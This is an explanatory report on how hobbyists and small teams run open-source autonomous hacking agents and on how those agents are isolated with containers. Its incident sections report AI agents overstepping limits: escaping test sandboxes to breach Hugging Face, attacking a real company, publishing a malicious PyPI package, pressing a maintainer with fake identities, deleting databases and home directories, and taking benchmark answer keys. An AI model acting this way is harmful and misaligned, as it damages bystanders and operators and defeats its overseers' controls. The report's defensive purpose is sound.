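# Security practices of hobbyists and small teams who run autonomous hacking agents

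## What autonomous hacking agents are and who runs them

An autonomous hacking agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs security tools against a computer system, reads the results and decides the next step itself. Several are free and open source and can run on an ordinary laptop. The operator is the person or small team who installs the agent, gives it a target and starts it. After that, the operator may have little to do until the agent produces its report.

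The lawful use of these programs is the penetration test, an attack that a system's owner has permitted in order to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The systems and actions the owner permits are called the scope. An owner might allow tests of a web shop but not of the payment company behind it, or allow everything except attempts to overload the server. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev and Nath, 2026) divides a traditional test into reconnaissance, scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, exploiting them, exploring what an intruder could do from there, and reporting. Software has long handled parts of this work, with a human analyst reading each result and deciding what to try next. In these programs, a language model reads the results and makes those decisions.

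### How the loop works

Suppose a student wants to practise on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop that the nonprofit OWASP maintains for training. She starts a copy on her laptop and gives the agent its address. The agent's software sends the model her goal and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request for a port scanner, a program that lists the network services a machine offers. The software runs the scanner and sends back the output. It shows a single web server, so the model requests a browser and opens the front page, where it finds a login form and a search box. It adds both to its list of things to examine and picks a tool for the first. Dev and Nath call this an observe–plan–act loop. It repeats until the model judges the job done or the operator's time or money runs out.

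The model produces only text. Ordinary code around it turns the text into commands, so a control meant to stop a bad command has to act in that code or further out. The student approved nothing after starting the agent. Much of what the model read came from the target. That is harmless with Juice Shop, but less so when a stranger controls the target.

Her laptop is the host, the computer that runs the agent's software. The agent's tools usually run in a container, a set of processes that have their own view of files and network but share the host's operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware). How much protection the container gives depends on its settings. Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment. It includes the scan of Juice Shop, requests to the company that hosts the model, and any requests to download extra tools. The agent would be useless without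 egress, so the operator has to allow some.

### The main open-source frameworks

PentestGPT began as a research prototype, which Gelei Deng and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. According to Dev and Nath, the original design had a person check the model's proposed actions before they ran. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT*, the current version uses Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and by default goes from reconnaissance through exploitation to a written walkthrough with no human in the loop. The older interactive design remains as a separate legacy program.

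PentAGI, from a developer group named VXControl, divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator receives the goal and directs a researcher, a developer that plans the attack, and an executor that runs commands in containers. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes it as automating a professional penetration tester's whole workflow. Its minimum requirements are modest: two virtual processors, 4 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk.

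Strix runs teams of agents against an application and tries to confirm each flaw with a working demonstration. Its makers built it for developers and security teams who want faster results than manual testing provides, and they list bug-bounty research among its uses.

*Shannon*, made by the security company Keygraph, reads an application's source code, attacks a running copy, and reports only the flaws it has exploited. Keygraph recommends the free edition for testing one's own applications locally and sells a larger platform to organisations. A full run takes 1 to 1.5 hours and costs about $50 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now an old model.

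CAI combines several specialised agents with a wide choice of models and outside tools. Dev and Nath single out how far users can extend it.

RedAmon covers the widest range of tasks of the six. It maps a target, exploits what it finds, moves on through the network, then writes fixes and submits them as proposed changes to the application's code. Its maintainers advertise the whole process as needing no human intervention, although an operator can steer the agent by chat or turn on approval steps. The maintainers intend it for authorised testing, education and research.

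### The operators

These projects describe their users only through advertised purposes and a few testimonials, none of it based on a survey. Four kinds of operator appear in these descriptions, and they face quite different risks.

Learners work on practice targets. Keygraph demonstrates Shannon on Juice Shop and two other deliberately vulnerable applications, and RedAmon comes with its own vulnerable test containers. These targets hold nothing of value, so a mistake mostly endangers the learner's own computer and other devices on its network.

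Bug-bounty hunters look for flaws in the systems of companies that pay outsiders to report them. The companies publish rules on what hunters may test, but the systems are usually live and have real customers. Some toolmakers advise against using their agents on such systems. Keygraph, for example, warns users not to run Shannon on production systems, because its attacks can create users, change or delete data, and cause unintended side effects. Hunters who use these tools for bounty work are therefore likely to go against that advice.

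Developers run hacking agents against their own applications, often automatically. Strix's makers provide a workflow that starts a test whenever a programmer proposes a code change. The developer has permission by default and usually has a disposable copy of the application to attack. Problems arise when that copy shares a database or passwords with the live service.

Small consultancies test for paying clients, so they handle other people's systems and confidential findings under contract. RedAmon has features that suit this work: it produces client-ready reports and can import a client's written rules of engagement into its settings. Help Net Security advises checking what usage data PentestGPT sends out before using it on a client's systems. These groups can overlap. One of RedAmon's two published case studies describes an intern who used it for reconnaissance during a company placement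 and was presumably both a learner and part of a professional team.

### How many there are

Nobody has a good count of the people who run autonomous hacking agents. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 20,060 stars and 2,105 forks for the agent Strix on 16 February 2026, about six months after the project appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub. A later, undated list gives Strix 25,717 stars. Keygraph's agent Shannon had about 47,200 stars and 5,400 forks by August 2026.

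These figures measure attention. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add in one click without downloading anything, and many people run software they never star. A fork is a copy of the code under another account. People make one to propose a change, build a variant, or keep the code in case the original disappears.

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use an agent. The automated workflow for Strix reinstalls the program for every proposed code change, so one busy team could generate hundreds of downloads a month. A consultancy that downloads a container image once and shares it among ten staff would add only one to the count. PentestGPT's usage data might be a better measure, since the program reports the type of target, the duration and whether the run finished. But the data counts sessions rather than people, and it omits everyone who opts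 out.

Most people who starred these projects have probably never run a test. If one in twenty had, which is a guess, Shannon alone would have more than 2,000 operators.

### Why practice matters more as models improve

A careless set-up does little harm while the model is too weak to get anywhere, but this protection is disappearing as models improve. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had completed a far harder simulated attack by December. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had not deliberately built a way into this second network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it.

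Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but with a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

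The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A hobbyist using the public version is unlikely to have the same success. The lack of a security team makes the result less relevant to a bank than to small operators. A home network or a ten-person firm probably has nobody watching either, and it is unlikely to be as well secured as the institute's network. The median price is about that of three or four full Shannon runs.

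Safeguards on AI models may not hold for long, because users can strip them out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models also cost less to run. A long attack run that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

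If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, sometime between March and June 2027. The institute does not forecast this, and cautions that it cannot tell from its measurements whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that began in April. Strix, PentAGI and RedAmon already accept models that an operator runs privately, so a hobbyist would not have to wait for new software.

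A better model may also misread its instructions less often, which would make accidents less likely, though it is hard to say by how much. But when something does go wrong, the loss is larger. If an operator enters the wrong address, a weak agent leaves some odd entries in a stranger's logs, while a strong one may break into the stranger's system.

### Accident, negligence and misuse

The same damage can result from an accident, negligence or deliberate misuse. It is an accident if a developer tests a disposable copy of an application, as the instructions advise, and loses customer records because a colleague had connected the copy to the live database without telling anyone. If the developer had read the warning about production systems and attacked the live site anyway to save an hour, the loss would be negligence, because a careful person would have heeded the warning. It is deliberate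 misuse when the operator knows they don't have permission.

Accidents can happen even to careful professionals. On 28 July, security monitoring at the AI Security Institute flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent being tested had done something its testers had not approved. They began reviewing its activity within minutes, which a hobbyist who has left an agent running overnight could not do.

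Misuse of these agents is growing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has named PentAGI and RedAmon among the frameworks that attackers are using against organisations (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). ThreatBook discontinued its open-source tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available (The Hacker News, 2026, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*).

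Which controls work depends on whether the harm comes from an accident, negligence or an attack. A container with sensible settings can limit an accident, and it can protect a negligent operator who leaves those settings alone. It does almost nothing to stop an attacker, who can remove any restriction from software on their own machine. Companies that host the code, rent out the servers or supply the model can restrict attackers to some extent, but they often cannot tell an authorised test from a crime because the commands look the same.

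Collateral damage is unintended harm from an agent's work to its operator, the target's owner or bystanders. Operators can lose files, passwords or the keys to their paid accounts, or face a large bill from a model provider. The target's owner can lose data or have a service go down, even after agreeing to the test. Bystanders, who never agreed to it, include other customers on a shared server, people whose records are in the target's database, and whoever owns an address that an operator typed by mistake.

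## What accidents have been reported, and what the reports can show

Hobbyists have published very few accounts of hacking agents that went wrong. A search of the frameworks' issue trackers, Hacker News, Reddit and bug-bounty forums found a handful of relevant posts. No operator in these posts blamed PentestGPT, PentAGI, Strix, Shannon, CAI or RedAmon for damage to someone else's system. The better documented accidents come from coding agents and from in-house tests run by AI developers and a government institute. These accidents are useful for comparison because the models and mistakes are similar, but none involved a hobbyist running a penetration test.

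### Accounts from small operators

The most detailed account is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). It describes an agent that appeared on 9 May 2026 on DN42, a volunteer network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. The agent's operator, who used the name JertLinc, had told it to join the network and build an index of it, which Lan Tian took to mean scanning every machine for open services. The operator had also given it a key to an Amazon Web Services account, which let it rent computers. DN42's members argued with the agent and tried to run up its network traffic charges and trap it in useless work. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30, roughly the price of 130 full Shannon runs.

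Lan Tian quotes dated chat messages and the agent's public request to join, so the main events are well supported, though the bill would be harder for an outsider to check. This is a borderline case because a general-purpose agent was doing reconnaissance. The members' teasing was mild compared with what a hostile target could plant for an agent to read.

In *I let an AI agent loose on my network*, Denny Sentinel describes giving the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 full administrative control of the machine that ran a home lab's virtual computers, presumably in 2026, and asking for a penetration test. By this account, the agent found credentials in a forgotten backup file on an unrelated server, and within 12 minutes it controlled the system that built the author's software, the store that held the finished builds, and a workstation. Nobody else has confirmed the account. The equipment seems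 to have belonged to the author, who had asked for a test of the whole lab, so the agent may never have left its scope. But the author had misjudged how far it could get with one forgotten file.

*When AI Agents Start Attacking* describes a milder case. An agent tested its owner's website while the owner watched, and it left junk comments that the owner then removed. The agent itself narrates the post, so the post is weak evidence for anything beyond the junk comments. The post also discusses hackerbot-claw, an agent that obtained an access token for the open-source security scanner Trivy in February 2026 and used it to wreck the project's repository. The intent of whoever ran hackerbot-claw is unclear, so it would be wrong to count this as an accident.

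### Agents that strayed in companies' own runs

Companies that run many hacking agents see more of them stray. Aikido, which sells AI penetration tests, describes agents that follow a link from the target's website to another site, such as X or Reddit, and keep testing as though that site were in scope. Phillippe Dourassov, who leads this work at Aikido, put the share of agents that "aren't always sensible" at five percent. That would be about a dozen in a job with 250 agents, a number Aikido mentions. The five percent figure sounds like a rule of thumb, and Aikido sells the technical block that stops such agents. The mistake is still plausible, and an operator whose framework lacked such a block might see nothing unusual on the screen.

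More useful evidence comes from ProjectDiscovery, a security company whose free scanning tools many of these agents use. *Oh My Rogue Agent*, by one of its researchers, describes several months of tests, up to July 2026, on publicly available models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. About 20% of the solutions used a weakness that the designers had not intended. Most of these may have been ingenious and harmless, but some agents went outside their target system. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, got into the company's own record-keeping service and found the answers to every other exercise in the batch. In three runs, a model entered the network of a different exercise and submitted that exercise's flag.

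None of these agents reached a stranger's system. The company ran them on a private network with nothing else on it, allowed web searches but no general internet access, and stopped each run after 60 calls to the model. It also capped spending at an average of $10 to $20 a run. The researcher says most of the incidents came from ordinary configuration mistakes, and estimates that such mistakes are 10 to 100 times more common than software flaws an agent could exploit.

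This is the evidence closest to a hobbyist's situation, because anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B and make a configuration mistake. The surroundings differ, because a hobbyist's agent may share a home network with a family's file server.

### Coding agents that deleted their users' data

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing programming work, not hacking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it took nine seconds for a single request to the hosting company Railway to delete the database and all the backups stored alongside it.

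According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that months of data were wiped out. The Verge reports that the company eventually got its data back.

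Some of the detail comes from the chatbot's own explanation, which Crane called a confession, so The Verge advises treating it with caution. A model asked about its behaviour will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is right. The deletion and the outage matter most, and the evidence for them does not depend on that explanation. Hacking agents routinely search for stray tokens, so an agent will probably find a powerful one that its operator leaves on the same machine.

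Similar losses have happened on personal computers. Docker's series *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells a Reddit post of 8 December 2025 by a user who had asked Claude Code to clean up an old project. The agent deleted the user's entire home directory, including documents and stored passwords, and the user could not recover them. The series also cites a GitHub report from 28 November 2025 of another home directory lost in a different way. In a third case it describes, the investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy his wife's desktop in early 2026. He had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

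Docker makes container software, so it has a commercial reason to collect these stories. The Reddit post is one person's account, but the GitHub report gives a specific technical cause that other programmers could check. None of the mistakes needed a hacking tool, and a penetration-testing agent that runs on a laptop outside any container could make the same ones.

### Test agents that broke into real companies

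In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out and took the benchmark's answers from Hugging Face's live database. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. In an August technical report, OpenAI (2026) described the testing as routine.

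OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

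In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was up for about an hour, and it ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model used credentials from the scanner to go further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after finding evidence that the company was real.

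Anthropic (2026) soon revised this account in a longer assessment, which disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no other case as severe. The assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk, which the July account had not mentioned.

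Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and that the models acted recklessly. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A hobbyist's interpretation of a single log deserves less confidence, since Anthropic had full records and its own interpretability researchers and still had to revise its explanation.

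The AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own case through the Tor alert of 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

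Hexnode reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed a separate case, in which a misconfigured test let one of its models exploit a real website. The developer Simon Willison's running list of accidental cyberattacks by AI (2026) includes Google's confirmation that its Gemini model hacked three companies.

All of these accounts come from the organisations responsible, which had reasons to present themselves well. But the organisations admitted things that reflect badly on them, and they have notified many of the people affected, who could contradict their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also arranged outside reviews that include METR, an independent evaluator, and AISI has said it intends to do the same. These cases are therefore much better supported than anything hobbyists have posted.

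### Why one incident per 47,000 runs is not an accident rate

Anthropic's July figures are three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000. Counting the six affected runs instead gives about one per 23,500. Three incidents are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent of one another, a standard 95% confidence interval would range from about one per 16,000 runs to one per 228,000.

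AISI reported ten affected runs in 122, which is 8.2%, or about one in 12, and more than 1,900 times Anthropic's share. Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems without permission, while AISI counted any action beyond the test's limits, including failed attempts. AISI had also opened the internet to every run, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have reached it. If only 1,000 of those runs had a usable connection (an invented number), six affected runs would be one in 167. Dividing the four known incidents by the 481 million transcripts of the later search gives one per 120 million, which is no more meaningful. BTW Media makes this objection to the July figure, saying that 141,006 is the scope of a review and not a general failure rate.

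The choice of model also matters. AISI's numbers imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

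None of these rates can be applied to hobbyists, whose circumstances differ in ways that could make incidents either more or less likely. Hobbyists who use a hosted model normally get the filters that the testers had turned off, but those who run an open-weight model at home do not. Anthropic says its current filters would have blocked the first three incidents it found. Hobbyists' targets range from worthless practice systems to live ones, and their internet connection is nearly always open. However, a Shannon run is far shorter than the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Incidents are also counted only if somebody reads the logs.

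If Shannon has 2,000 operators, as guessed earlier, and each runs it 20 times a year, that makes 40,000 runs a year. At one incident per 47,000 runs, they would produce less than one incident a year. At AISI's rate, more than 3,000 of them would include an out-of-bounds action. Nothing published shows which rate is closer to the truth. For operators who attack live systems over an open connection, the true rate is probably well above one per 47,000, because in Anthropic's tests the agent could reach a real system only after someone made a configuration mistake.

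### Which control failed in each case

The reports are better evidence of how accidents happen than of how often they happen. Most cases involved a failure of at least one of four controls: a correct target, limited credentials, a restricted network, and a person who must approve risky steps. Most accidents needed two failures at once, so choosing the main one is partly a judgement.

| Case | Main failure | What else was missing | Who reported it |
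|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the matching name | Wrong target | A closed network | Anthropic |
| Agents that followed links off the target | Wrong target | A block on other destinations | Aikido |
| PocketOS database | Excess credentials | Approval before deletion, separate backups | The company's founder |
| Home lab taken over in 12 minutes | Excess credentials | Barriers between machines | The lab's owner |
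| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Open network | Approval before publishing | Anthropic |
| Fake identities on an open-source project | Open network, by choice | Live monitoring, stated limits | AISI |
| DN42 scan | No approval step | A spending cap | A writer on the DN42 network |
| Deleted home directory | No approval step | A container around the agent | The user, on Reddit |

The break-in at Hugging Face fits none of the four well. OpenAI had restricted the network and the models overcame the restriction, which is a reason not to rely on any single barrier. This kind of accident is probably the least likely for a hobbyist today, since it took models with reduced safeguards and a great deal of computing time. A hobbyist's agent usually has an unrestricted connection already.

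Several of the cases involved vague instructions. Anthropic's prompts never stated which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to leave outside people and services alone. ProjectDiscovery found that an agent with a loose goal, such as "hack this site", examined a wider area than one with a specific request. Most of its agents' detours had come from searching for source code, which they rarely did after the company began telling them they would have no access to it.

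Clear instructions do not work equally well on every model. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Operators cannot know in advance which kind of model they have, so a written scope needs a stronger safeguard as well.

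An approval step might have helped in more of these cases than any other control. A person asked to confirm the deletion of a live database, the publication of a package or the rental of another server would have had a chance to prevent PocketOS's loss, the PyPI attack and the DN42 bill. It would have helped less in the Opus 4.7 runs, because a tired operator could easily approve an attack on a company with the expected name.

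### Why operators' accidents stay out of sight

Hobbyists and small teams have good reasons not to report an accident. Entering a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, so an honest account might amount to a confession. A bounty hunter who admits to damaging a live service could lose the reward and be banned from the programme, and a consultancy could lose the client. Some people probably also keep quiet out of embarrassment. The DN42 operator's mistake became a public joke, and somebody else wrote it up.

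Many operators would never know that they had something to report. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about credentials exposed during its own investigation.

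Other cases went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Each of these organisations kept full transcripts and employed people who could interpret them, whereas a hobbyist who deletes the container after each run destroys the only record of what happened.

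The victims may not notice either. When Anthropic first wrote to the three organisations it knew of, it reached two, and neither had detected the intrusion. A victim who checks the logs will probably find an unfamiliar address and some failed logins, much like the automated scanning that any public server receives. These entries would not show that the source was a student's misdirected agent.

The reports cluster in late July and early August 2026, but some of the incidents happened months earlier. Anthropic found them in a search it started because OpenAI had disclosed its own case, so the cluster isn't evidence of a sudden outbreak. Nobody has carried out a similar search of hobbyists' runs.

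Some kinds of accident are also more likely than others to become public. PocketOS's customers noticed the outage, and JertLinc received a bill. Someone who loses a home directory finds out at once and may post about it to ask for help. An agent that enters the wrong company's server and copies a few records does not harm its operator, and may leave no trace that the company would recognise. The published accounts therefore probably underrepresent bystanders, even compared with the other people these agents harm.

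## How frameworks separate the agent from the operator's computer

In December 2025, Claude Code deleted a user's home directory. A container would probably have limited the damage to the project folder, because the agent could not have reached anything else. PentAGI and Strix both run their agents' commands in containers. How well this protects the operator depends on a few options, which the framework usually sets.

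### What a container separates and what it shares

An ordinary program runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can open that person's documents and see what else the computer is running. A process in a container normally can do neither. If an agent in a container deletes every file it can find, the operator loses the container's contents and any folders she shared with it, but she can start a fresh container in seconds.

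The shared kernel enforces this separation, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Regular updates fix most such flaws. If configuration mistakes are as common as ProjectDiscovery's researcher estimates, a hobbyist should worry about settings before kernel flaws.

Some container settings control the powers of root, the Linux administrator account. Linux divides these powers into privileges called capabilities. By Palo Alto Networks' count, Docker gives a container 14 capabilities by default and withholds 23. Root inside a container is therefore much weaker than root on the host, unless someone grants the withheld capabilities.

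### The Docker socket

Docker starts and stops containers through a background service, which runs as root on a standard Linux installation. Programs send it commands through the Docker socket. If a container has access to the socket, a program inside can use the service to start new containers with far more access than the original container has. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that mounting the socket gives an agent full access to a service with root-level privileges.

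Developers share the Docker socket with agents for convenience. An agent with access to it can start a fresh container for an unusual tool or build a copy of the target to practise on. Outside hacking frameworks, one sandbox for general-purpose agents shared the socket automatically until July 2026, according to AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026). Docker sells a hardened mode, Enhanced Container Isolation, that blocks access to the socket by default and lets administrators make exceptions for images they trust.

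On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker Desktop usually runs containers inside a virtual machine, so the socket gives control of that virtual machine rather than direct control of the computer. The operator's files are still at risk if Docker Desktop shares them with the virtual machine, and on a Mac it normally shares users' home folders.

### Raw network access

When a browser opens a website, it asks the kernel for a connection, and the kernel composes the packets (small units of data). Scanning tools often need to compose their own. A common fast port scan sends only the opening packet of a connection to each port and reads the reply. Tools that search a local network for devices send another type of packet, which ordinary programs never handle themselves. Both need a capability called NET_RAW. Another, NET_ADMIN, lets a program change addresses, routes and firewall rules, for example to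 set up a private link into a client's network. jokob-sk's *Missing Network Capabilities*, a help page for a network-monitoring program, lists port scanning and device discovery among the functions that fail without such capabilities.

Much web testing needs neither. A student attacking Juice Shop already knows the address and port. A scanner can usually fall back on ordinary connections, though some tools may need different settings.

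Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* notes that Docker grants NET_RAW by default. A framework that adds both NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN to a standard Docker container is therefore only adding NET_ADMIN. Datadog still recommends removing NET_RAW where nothing needs it, because an intruder in the container could use it to forge network traffic. The forged packets could reach other containers on the same Docker network, possibly including the framework's database.

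Both capabilities normally apply only to the container's own network, but they apply to the host's network if the operator shares it with the container. Another hacking agent, Apex, comes with a configuration that adds NET_ADMIN. A comment in the configuration suggests host networking on Linux "for full network access". An operator who follows the suggestion may let the agent change her laptop's routes and firewall.

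### Mounted folders

A mounted folder is a folder on the host that also appears inside the container, so any file the agent deletes there is deleted from the host too. Anthropic advises developers to mount only the folders an agent needs and to make them read-only where possible.

Read-only access stops an agent from deleting files but not from stealing the credentials in them. Source code folders often contain a settings file with database passwords or cloud keys, which an agent that can read the folder can use. PocketOS lost its database when an agent used a token it had found. An operator who shares her whole home folder to save typing also gives the agent her browser profile and login keys.

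### PentAGI on one machine

PentAGI's standard set-up provides much less isolation than VXControl promises in the README, the introductory page of the code repository. According to the README, all operations run in a sandboxed Docker environment "with complete isolation", and a copy from 25 February 2026 has the same wording.

If the student from the Juice Shop example installs PentAGI on a Linux laptop, the installer needs access to the Docker socket, so she must either run it as root or add her account to the docker group. PentAGI's README correctly describes membership of that group as equivalent to root. Joining the group is the worse choice for her because the access lasts. Any program she runs later, including an ordinary coding agent, could use the socket without asking for her password.

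Docker then starts four containers: the main PentAGI service, a database, a web scraper and a small program that reports on the database. When she enters a target, the main service uses Docker to start another container, the worker, which runs the agent's commands. The service removes the worker when the test ends.

The main service runs as root because it needs the socket to start workers. Root and socket access together give it control of the laptop. The model's commands run in a worker, so a mistaken deletion should affect only that worker. But the main service also processes the model's output and the tools' results, and a hostile target can influence both. A flaw in that processing could expose the host even if the worker's isolation held.

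PentAGI has had at least one sandbox flaw, in the code that communicates with Docker. OSV's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry dated 6 July, says the flaw affects versions up to 2.1.0 and that an attacker with limited access to PentAGI could exploit it remotely. The entry rates it medium severity, 5.3 out of 10, and says a proposed fix was awaiting acceptance. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14784*, which uses an index dated 17 November, still lists no fixed version. The public description is too short to show whether a malicious target could trigger the flaw through the agent.

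According to the README, PentAGI's main service can run as an ordinary user if it connects to Docker over the network instead of through the socket file. This adds little security if the connection leads to the same Docker service on the same laptop, because anyone who controls the main service can still send commands to Docker.

### Whether the workers get the socket too

The settings page in PentAGI's documentation lists DOCKER_INSIDE, which gives the agents' containers access to the Docker socket, and DOCKER_NET_ADMIN as "true" by default. If the page is right, an agent could use the socket to take over the operator's computer without exploiting a flaw in the main service. A model that misunderstood its task could also stop or delete unrelated containers on the same computer with ordinary Docker commands.

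A default can sit in three places: the program's code, the example settings file that operators copy, and the installer, which writes a settings file of its own. They may disagree, and the documentation leaves the matter open:

- **Code.** An extract on PentAGI's page about its security tools always adds NET_RAW, and adds NET_ADMIN only if the setting is on. It shows what the switch does but not its starting position. The page calls NET_ADMIN optional, which fits poorly with a default of "true". The extract does not cover the socket.
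- **Example settings file.** The settings page describes this file as containing every available option, so its list of defaults may come from there. That would make it accurate for anyone who copies the file, and perhaps for nobody else.
- **Installer.** The installation page mentions "optimal default settings" without listing either option. The guide to the two-machine set-up tells operators to open the installer's Docker menu and set both to "true". That instruction would be unnecessary if the installer had already done so, although the guide may simply list every field.

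These documentation pages are weaker evidence than the README because they are undated, hosted on Mintlify and have no clear author. The main service's use of root and the socket is well established. Workers probably also have access to the socket when operators copy the example file, but it is uncertain whether they do when operators use the installer.

An operator can check her copy in a few minutes. Both settings should be "false" in the .env file. If either is missing, another default applies, so it is safer to start a test on a harmless target and run Docker's "inspect" command on the worker container, which lists its mounts and added capabilities. Without access to the Docker socket, the agent can't start its own containers, but this matters little for most web tests.

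The settings page also lists 0.0.0.0 as the default address for ports that the workers open, so these ports accept connections from every network the laptop has joined. The web interface, by default, accepts connections only from the laptop itself.

### PentAGI on two machines

VXControl strongly recommends that "production deployments or security-sensitive environments" run the workers on a second server. A student's laptop wouldn't usually count as either, but it probably holds her photos, passwords and coursework, so she has more to lose than a company with a spare server.

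In this design, the main service stays on the first machine and sends commands over an encrypted connection to Docker on the second. The second machine runs two copies of Docker. The outer copy starts the workers, and the inner copy runs in its own container. The workers get the inner copy's socket, so an agent can create containers without directly controlling the outer copy.

The inner copy is a weak barrier because its container runs in privileged mode, which removes most of the usual restrictions. An operator should assume that an agent that tries to break out could take over the whole second machine. Most of the protection comes from keeping her files, model-provider keys and the main service on a different computer.

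The PentAGI guide to this set-up has 31 numbered steps:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Record the second machine's address | 1 |
| Install Docker, on both machines | 3 |
| Set up the outer Docker and its certificates | 10 |
| Set up the inner Docker and its certificates | 8 |
| Move the certificates to the main machine | 4 |
| Install and configure PentAGI | 5 |

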